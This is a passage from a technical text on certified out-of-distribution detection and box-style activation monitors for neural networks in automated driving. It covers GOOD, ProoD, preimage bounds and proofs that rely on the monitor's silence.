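The best-developed certificates of this kind concern the classifier's confidence instead of a stored record. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduced GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. The method trains a network to have low confidence on unfamiliar images and uses IBP to prove that the confidence stays low throughout a neighbourhood around an image.

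The calculation begins with IBP bounds $\underline{h}_i \le h_i \le \overline{h}_i$ on the last hidden layer. The output layer computes a score, or logit, $f_a = \sum_i W_{ai} h_i + b_a$ for each class $a$. Bounding every logit separately would lose the dependence between them, so the method first subtracts the weights of two classes and then bounds the difference $f_a - f_b$:

$$D_{ab} = \sum_i \Big[\max(W_{ai} - W_{bi}, 0)\,\overline{h}_i + \min(W_{ai} - W_{bi}, 0)\,\underline{h}_i\Big] + b_a - b_b .$$

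The softmax function gives class $a$ the probability $1/\sum_b e^{f_b - f_a}$. Since $f_b - f_a$ is at least $-D_{ab}$, the confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood satisfies

$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \max_a \frac{1}{\sum_b e^{-D_{ab}}} .$$

If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits of two classes, this bound is 85% within a radius of 0.1 around $(0.5, 0.5)$. Bounding the logits separately would give 89%. The lowest possible value with two classes is 50%, so this untrained example is far from certified uncertainty.

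Training adds a penalty for unfamiliar images to the usual loss on familiar ones. For each unfamiliar image, the penalty is

$$\log\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_{a,b} D_{ab}\big)^2 + 1\Big).$$

The penalty reaches zero only when every $D_{ab}$ is at most zero, and the confidence bound is then $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Early in training, the differences can be several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary loss, and the logarithm keeps them from dominating it. Bitterwolf and colleagues also increase the radius and the penalty's weight gradually, because training can otherwise fail.

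The unfamiliar data consisted of 50 million images from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. Some of these images show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, so requiring certified uncertainty on them also lowers the confidence on familiar images. In each batch, a variant called GOOD-80 therefore applies the full penalty only to the 80% of unfamiliar images with the lowest penalties and sets the radius to zero for the rest.

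The table reports results on unfamiliar test sets not used in training. The guaranteed AUROC uses the proven upper bound on the confidence for each unfamiliar image instead of the confidence itself. The CIFAR-10 row is for GOOD-80. In the other rows, the full penalty applies to all unfamiliar images.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Radius | Accuracy (ordinary training) | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
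|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | clothing | 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits | letters | 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% (95.5%) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. Those columns are nearly equal for house numbers, but for letters the worst case could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%. Outlier exposure, which trains for low confidence on unfamiliar images without using bounds, scored 100.0% on house numbers against CIFAR-10 but fell to 62.5% under attack, well below GOOD's proven score.

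Accuracy suffers much less than in certified training around familiar images, where IBP training reached only 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. One likely reason is that the network doesn't have to tell unfamiliar images apart, so it can switch off most of its neurons on them, and a ReLU that stays inactive outputs an interval of width zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues found regions around unfamiliar images where their networks were completely flat, which also made attacks harder to run.

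### What a certified score means for a warning

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks images, but a monitor has to warn at a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass. An unfamiliar image whose proven bound is above the threshold ranks at or above at least 5% of the familiar images. If a share $q$ of unfamiliar images has such bounds, the guaranteed AUROC is at most $1 - 0.05q$. A guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% means $q$ is at most 38%, so at least 62% of unfamiliar images have certified warnings.

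The same argument is useless at the 0.125% false-alarm rate from Cheng's race track, because a guaranteed AUROC would have to exceed 99.875% to imply even one certified warning. The actual share of certified warnings could still be positive, but engineers would have to measure it at the threshold that gives this false-alarm rate.

### A separate certified detector

GOOD uses one network both to classify and to prove uncertainty, which limits the network to fairly shallow designs because IBP becomes too loose in deep ones. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, divide the work between two networks in a method called ProoD. A small network with five layers, the discriminator, estimates the probability $p(x)$ that an image is familiar. An ordinary deep classifier produces class probabilities $q_y(x)$, and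 the combined output is

$$p(x)\,q_y(x) + \frac{1 - p(x)}{K} .$$

The second term spreads the remaining probability evenly over the $K$ classes. Since $q_y(x)$ is at most 1, the combined confidence is at most $\frac{K-1}{K}\,p(x) + \frac{1}{K}$, whatever the classifier outputs. With ten classes and a proven upper bound of 0.3 on $p$, the confidence cannot exceed 37%. IBP only has to bound the discriminator's single output, and only around unfamiliar images.

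Accuracy stays high because mixing in an even distribution never changes which class has the highest probability. The classifier can therefore have any design, and its accuracy depends only on its own training. That training uses the combined output, with the discriminator fixed, and also pushes the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images. The classifier handles most unperturbed unfamiliar images, and the discriminator limits confidence when an attacker misleads the classifier.

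The results below are for a radius of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs of nine types of animal.

| Familiar images | Accuracy (ordinary training) | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% (95.0%) | house numbers | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% (77.4%) | house numbers | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 97.3% (96.3%) | flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |

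The claim of almost no loss holds for accuracy and for detection without an attack, where outlier exposure scores 92.3% on CIFAR-100 and 96.9% on Restricted ImageNet. The guaranteed scores are much lower. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator alone has a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6% against house numbers, but only 72.6% without an attack. Meinke and colleagues raise its output by a constant before training the classifier, which improves detection without an attack but weakens the guarantee.

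They also tested a fixed threshold that lets 95% of familiar images pass. None of the methods they compared, including ProoD, gave a useful provable limit on the share of perturbed unfamiliar images that also pass. On these datasets, the certificates therefore show that unfamiliar images tend to rank lower, but they do not provide a dependable alarm.

A more recent method, from *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), adds random noise to an image many times and computes a detection score for each noisy copy. It combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary, since scores tend to vary more on unfamiliar images. The method needs no retraining and gains up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods, but the evidence for its robustness comes from tests against attacks rather than a proof.

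*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) proves that its detector rejects every adversarial example within a given Euclidean distance of a clean image, though the detector also raises false alarms on clean images. An earlier framework by Shumailov and colleagues guarantees that every input it flags is adversarial, but it misses some attacks. The better choice depends on whether a false alarm or a missed detection does more harm.

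### Bounding everything the monitor accepts

All the certificates so far need examples of unfamiliar inputs. A different approach starts from the accepted set and works backwards to the inputs that lead to it, which form its preimage. In the small network, the preimage of the robust box from exact bounds is the square

$$0.9 \le x_1 \le 1.3, \qquad 0.2 \le x_2 \le 0.6 .$$

The monitor warns on every input outside this square, including untested ones. Only half of the square lies within $\Delta = 0.1$ of a training input. For the record built with IBP, the preimage is a larger square, and 22% of it lies within that distance.

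*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for computing a region that provably contains the preimage of any output set described by linear inequalities, meaning all the inputs that the network maps into that set. A min-max monitor's limits have this form, so the method applies if we cut the network off after the monitored layer. Every input outside the computed region is then guaranteed to trigger a warning. An on-off record is harder because it is a union of many such sets, one for each stored word.

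Ordinary bound propagation gives almost meaningless bounds here because the starting region contains all valid inputs. The algorithm, INVPROP, also uses the condition on the output. Requiring a monitored neuron to lie between its limits restricts the neurons before it, and their tighter bounds improve those of other neurons. INVPROP repeats this tightening and then computes the smallest value of $c \cdot x$ for several directions $c$. Each result excludes everything on one side of a straight boundary, and the remaining region contains the preimage.

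Kotha and colleagues tested this on a detector with two inputs and hidden layers of 200 neurons. The first region was 4.4 times as large as the true preimage, partly because its straight boundaries could not follow the dents in the preimage's shape. Splitting the input space into four quadrants reduced this ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds.

Such a region may also contain inputs the monitor rejects, so it doesn't show which inputs the monitor accepts. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, also compute regions that lie entirely inside the preimage. For the same detector, computing these regions took 6.9 seconds, and they covered 90% of the preimage. Together, the inner and outer regions divide all inputs into certainly accepted, certainly rejected and undecided. For an activation monitor, engineers could search the inner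 region for inputs that should have caused a warning.

The methods don't extend easily to whole images. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. In their tests on traffic signs, Björklund and colleagues varied only a patch of at most 6 by 6 pixels. With ten minutes per patch, they reached the 90% target in 70% of cases on a small convolutional network. A box around the preimage would also be fairly uninformative for images, since a single pixel can usually take any value in some accepted image.

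Brightness is a more promising use because it adds only one variable. If we add $b$ to both coordinates of the training input $(1.0, 0.5)$, the robust monitor from exact bounds accepts the result only for $-0.1 \le b \le 0.1$, so it is certain to warn on every larger change. Engineers could compute such a range for each scene on a test track to find out how dark the scene must become before a warning is certain.

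### Whether one monitor can give both guarantees

The following table compares the two kinds of neighbourhood guarantee.

| | Guaranteed silence | Guaranteed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | within $\Delta$ of a training input | within $\varepsilon$ of a listed unfamiliar input |
| Data needed | the training set | also a collection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Effect of loose bounds | fewer detections, but the guarantee holds | the certificate itself may fail |
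| Retraining | none | none to check a monitor, but often needed to certify many inputs |

A version of GOOD trained without the worst-case penalty shows why retraining is needed. Its guaranteed AUROC was zero on every test set, although it ranked ordinary unfamiliar images about as well as outlier exposure did. An activation monitor on an ordinary deep network would probably have the same problem with IBP. Tighter bounds might certify some warnings, but they take more computation.

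Nothing prevents a single monitor from giving both guarantees for different inputs. In the small network, the record built with IBP and $\Delta = 0.1$ guarantees silence around both training inputs and a warning everywhere within 0.14 of $(0.5, 0.5)$. In general, if the unfamiliar input is at distance $D$ from the nearest training input, both guarantees are possible only if

$$\Delta + \varepsilon < D .$$

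Otherwise the two neighbourhoods would overlap, so a detector that must reject every adversarial image close to the training data cannot also guarantee silence there.

The network must also keep the two neighbourhoods apart at the monitored layer, which it fails to do for inputs that share a feature vector, such as $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(-9, 11)$.

A guaranteed limit on false alarms does little to ensure detection when unfamiliar inputs move towards familiar ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested this with a detector that updates itself during use and has a certified limit on false alarms. Attackers moved each unfamiliar input towards its nearest familiar neighbour in feature space. The limit held throughout, but detection fell from 61.5% to 4.1% when they moved the inputs halfway, and to 0.4% when they moved them three quarters of the way.

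The conflict remains if two monitors run side by side. If the car responds when either one warns, every warning that either monitor certifies is still guaranteed, but silence is certain only where both monitors guarantee it. ProoD doesn't guarantee silence around familiar images, so adding its discriminator to a robust activation monitor could reintroduce false alarms near the training data. If the car responds only when both warn, the robust monitor's guarantee of silence still holds, but a warning is certain only where both monitors certify it.

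Training could instead aim at both guarantees directly. For an unfamiliar image, the margin

$$\max_j\ \max(l_j - U_j,\ L_j - u_j)$$

is positive exactly when the one-neuron test succeeds. A loss could reward a larger margin around unfamiliar images while penalising wide intervals around familiar ones, as De Palma's does. The limits would change with the weights, so engineers would have to rebuild the record after training and check every certificate again.

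## What a larger box does to proofs about the rest of the network

The guarantees so far concern the monitor's own warnings, but a min-max monitor can also support a proof about the network's output. One of the two groups that invented the monitor did so for this purpose. Engineers split the network at the monitored layer. Before deployment, they prove that no feature vector in the stored box leads the later layers to an unsafe output. At runtime, the monitor checks that each feature vector lies in the box. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one part of an argument relies on an assumption that another part checks.

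### Splitting the network at the monitored layer

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) develops the scheme for networks that turn a camera image into a few numbers for the car's controller, such as the next waypoint. A typical requirement is that the network never produces an output that would steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. Proving this directly is impractical because the network may have millions of neurons, and nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels.

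Some networks in a car have inputs that are easy to describe. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) verifies a network that chooses which vehicle to follow from a list of up to ten detected vehicles. "Entries 9 and 10 are empty" is a simple constraint on the inputs, so a solver can check directly whether the network ever chooses an empty entry.

For images, Cheng, Huang and colleagues train a small extra network $h$, the characterizer, on images that people have labelled. It reads the feature vector at layer $k$ and returns 1 if the road bends to the right. The characterizer and the later layers start from the same feature vector, so the proof can leave out the pixels and all layers up to $k$. It has to show that

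$$\text{for every } z \in B: \quad h(z) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{G}^{k+1 \to n}(z) \notin S_{\text{risk}},$$

where $B$ is a set of feature vectors and $S_{\text{risk}}$ contains the unsafe outputs.

Whether the proof can succeed depends on $B$. If $B$ covers every possible image, the solver always finds counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without texture. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore take $B$ from the training data. Some images captured on the road may produce feature vectors outside $B$, so the proof holds only for frames that the monitor accepts.

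*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes realistic images in another way, by placing a decoder, a network that generates images from a few numbers, in front of the controller. It verifies the two networks together over a region of those numbers, so the proof covers only images the decoder can generate.

### A highway network from Audi

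Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied their scheme to an Audi network that computes the next waypoint and orientation. The network is a hot standby, a backup that runs alongside the main system. Its training data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in different weather and different lanes. The late layers contained only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which is affine after training, and linear inequalities described the unsafe outputs. The safety requirement can therefore be checked with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, here the ones that record which ReLUs are active. Solvers for these programs are exact, so given enough time they either prove the requirement or return a feature vector that violates it.

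The group proved, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, as long as the monitor raises no warning. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in the same situation, and they suspect that the cause is the network itself. A failed proof cannot confirm this, because the feature vector that violates the property may be one that no image produces.

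The characterizer also makes errors. For some properties, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, it barely beat chance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain that late layers discard information the output doesn't need. Even a good characterizer will miss some right-hand bends, and the proof doesn't cover those images. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a bend that the characterizer misses, the guarantee holds only with probability $1 - \gamma$. For instance, if one image in ten shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses 5% of them, $\gamma$ is 0.5%. At ten frames a second, the proof doesn't cover 180 frames an hour.

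The group gives no solving times, box sizes or error rates for the characterizers, so the study shows that such proofs are possible for a carmaker's network, but not how close they came to failing.

### Why a robust box is harder to prove safe

Enlarging a box keeps every counterexample already in it and may add new ones, so it can make a proof fail but can't make a failed proof succeed. Cheng's robust monitor interrupts the car less often than an ordinary one, but the proof must cover more feature vectors.

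Suppose the small network has one more layer, which outputs $z_1 + z_2$, and safety requires this sum to be at most 2. The largest sum in a box is the sum of its two upper limits. For the single training input $(1.0, 0.5)$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, whether the proof succeeds depends on the method used to compute the bounds.

| Bounds | Limits for $z_1$ | Limits for $z_2$ | Largest sum in the box | Requirement |
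|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.1, 0.5] | 1.7 | proved |
| IBP | [0.6, 1.4] | [−0.1, 0.7] | 2.1 | not proved |

No input in the neighbourhood makes $z_1 + z_2$ exceed 1.7, because the sum equals $2h_1 - 1.7$ and IBP itself limits $h_1$ to 1.7. At the corner $(1.4, 0.7)$ of the IBP box the sum is 2.1, which would require $h_1 = 1.9$. The box still includes this corner because IBP no longer applies the limit on $h_1$ once it has bounded $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately.

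The failed proof reflects a real violation. The monitor built with IBP accepts the input $(1.2, 0.7)$, which lies outside the neighbourhood, produces exactly $(1.4, 0.7)$ and violates the requirement. The monitor built from exact bounds warns on this input because $z_1$ is above 1.2.

Loose bounds also lower the largest $\Delta$ for which the proof succeeds. The largest sum is $1.3 + 4\Delta$ with exact bounds and $1.3 + 8\Delta$ with IBP. The proof therefore succeeds up to $\Delta = 0.175$ with exact bounds, but only up to $0.0875$ with IBP.

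### Tighter bounds

Computing tighter bounds takes more work before deployment but adds nothing to the runtime check. In the example, cutting the neighbourhood into four pieces and applying IBP to each lowers the upper limits to 1.3 and 0.6, which sum to 1.9, so the proof succeeds.

Upper limits that add up to 2 meet the requirement, so engineers don't need to tighten them further. They can use a verifier to check whether $z_1$ stays at or below 1.3 and $z_2$ at or below 0.7 throughout the neighbourhood, and the verifier can stop as soon as it has proved both.

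Many verifiers answer such questions by branch and bound, which splits unstable ReLUs into cases. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in α,β-CROWN's runs on five networks, at least 96.6% of the steps from a case to a subcase did not reduce the proven margin. Their method therefore makes several splits at once and goes back if it has made more than necessary. On 500 problems with handwritten digits and small colour photographs, it reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

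### Several boxes

Even with exact bounds, the proof can fail, because merging estimates into one box adds combinations of values that no neighbourhood contains. With the second training input, $(1.2, 0.3)$, the merged box from exact bounds is $[0.4, 1.2] \times [0.1, 0.9]$. The largest sum in this box is 2.1, although the sum never exceeds 1.7 in either neighbourhood. If the monitor keeps the two boxes $[0.8, 1.2] \times [0.1, 0.5]$ and $[0.4, 0.8] \times [0.5, 0.9]$ separate, the largest sum in each is 1.7 and the proof succeeds. Separate boxes do not help with IBP, because the largest sum in each is still 2.1.

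At runtime, the monitor has to find one box that contains the whole feature vector. For ten boxes over 84 neurons, this takes up to 1,680 comparisons. Each box also needs its own proof, but the proofs are independent, so they can run in parallel.

Wu and colleagues do not settle which clustering algorithm is best for monitoring. For a proof, engineers could refine the grouping by splitting only the boxes in which the solver finds a counterexample.

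### Relations between neurons

The monitor can also keep one box and store limits on combinations of neurons. In the Audi study, each neuron's lowest and highest values were often not enough for a proof, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons.

Whether the monitor excludes the corner $(1.4, 0.7)$ depends on which combination of $z_1$ and $z_2$ it stores. For the first training input, the difference $z_1 - z_2$ ranges from 0.3 to 1.1 within the neighbourhood. The difference at the corner is 0.7, so storing this range does not exclude it. IBP limits $h_1$ to $[1.3, 1.7]$, so the sum $z_1 + z_2 = 2h_1 - 1.7$ lies between 0.9 and 1.7. Storing this range excludes the corner, where the sum is 2.1. To obtain it, engineers must add the weights of $z_1$ and $z_2$ before computing the bounds. Adding the separate upper limits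 of $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives an upper limit of 2.1, which does not exclude the corner.

The limits on relations must also come from bound propagation. If the monitor stored only the sum at the training input, 1.3, almost any small change would trigger a warning and Lemma 1 would no longer hold.

For 84 neurons, checking the differences between adjacent neurons takes 83 subtractions and 166 comparisons per frame. An octagon, which limits the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, needs almost 14,000 comparisons. Henzinger and colleagues compared octagons on one layer of a digit classifier with boxes on four layers. The boxes detected more unfamiliar images, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. However, this test measured only the quality of the warnings, and an octagon that is a poor detector may still exclude the corner that makes a proof fail.

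### Reusing a proof after enlargement

Engineers who have already proved a requirement for the ordinary box may not need to start again for the robust one. A verifier that works layer by layer stores a set of possible values after each layer. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, push the enlarged box through the first few layers and check whether the results still fit inside one of the stored sets. If they do, the old proof covers the remaining layers.

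Their example has two inputs and the neurons

$$\begin{aligned} n_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), & n_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2), \\ n_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), & n_4 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3). \end{aligned}$$

When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, interval bounds limit $n_4$ to 12, and the old proof relies on this limit. Raising the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1 raises the interval bound to 12.4, which is too high for the old proof. But an exact solver finds that $n_4$ never exceeds 6.2 on the larger box, so the old proof still applies. The solver only has to handle these two layers, no matter how many follow.

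A Lipschitz constant gives a faster test. If the enlarged box extends at most 0.02 beyond the old one and the constant is 100, the outputs can move by at most 2. If the old proof bounded the outputs to $[1, 8]$, they now stay within $[-1, 10]$.

Cheng and Yan tested the approach on a one-tenth-scale model car. They built a box from the training data, with buffers added, then drove the car around a track and enlarged the box whenever an image fell outside it. In four cases, proving the requirement for the enlarged box took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. Perturbation estimates may widen many limits at once, so a robust box might fit inside the old sets less often.

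Slightly retraining the later layers doesn't affect the monitor's record, but it invalidates the proof. In the same experiment, a new proof took 4% to 38% of the original time.

### What depends on the monitor's silence

Suppose the proof succeeds for the robust box. If the monitor raises no warning on an image and the characterizer correctly recognises a right-hand bend, the network does not suggest steering far to the left. This holds even for unfamiliar images that the monitor fails to detect, so missing them does not violate this requirement. However, the guarantee depends on the characterizer, which is probably least reliable on unfamiliar images. When the monitor raises a warning, the proof does not cover the network's output, and the car needs a fallback.

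Lemma 1 ensures that the monitor raises no alarm on any input within $\Delta$ of a training input, so the proof is guaranteed before runtime to cover all of these inputs. An ordinary monitor gives this advance guarantee only for the training inputs themselves.

*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) gets a similar guarantee through training, without a box. Its loss uses interval bounds to measure how far a perturbation at a hidden layer could push the output beyond a tolerance around the correct answer. If the loss reaches zero, every input whose values at that layer are close enough to those of a training input gets an output within the tolerance. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs further away, whereas the proof over a box covers every input the monitor accepts.

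Engineers could also guarantee, without any proof, that every frame without a warning is safe. They would run the characterizer in the car and warn whenever it reports a right-hand bend and the network suggests steering far to the left. The proof adds a guarantee, before the car drives, that this combination never occurs inside the box.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states that a guarantee about a model applies to the real system only if all the assumptions connecting the two hold. Its survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, found that authors rarely state assumptions about neural networks explicitly. The box monitor checks only one assumption. The argument also assumes that the characterizer is right and that the car runs the verified weights. Widening the monitor's limits covers rounding errors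 only up to layer $k$, so the proof must also account for the car's arithmetic in the later layers. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployed hardware and software to do this with a reasonable amount of computation.

A safe output also doesn't guarantee a safe car, because the car's safety depends on the controller and the vehicle too. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the rest of the system and computes the weakest condition on the perception network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe. A runtime monitor then checks the outputs against this condition. Engineers could instead try to prove the condition with a box monitor, but the condition can apply to sequences of outputs, while the box proof covers one frame at a time.
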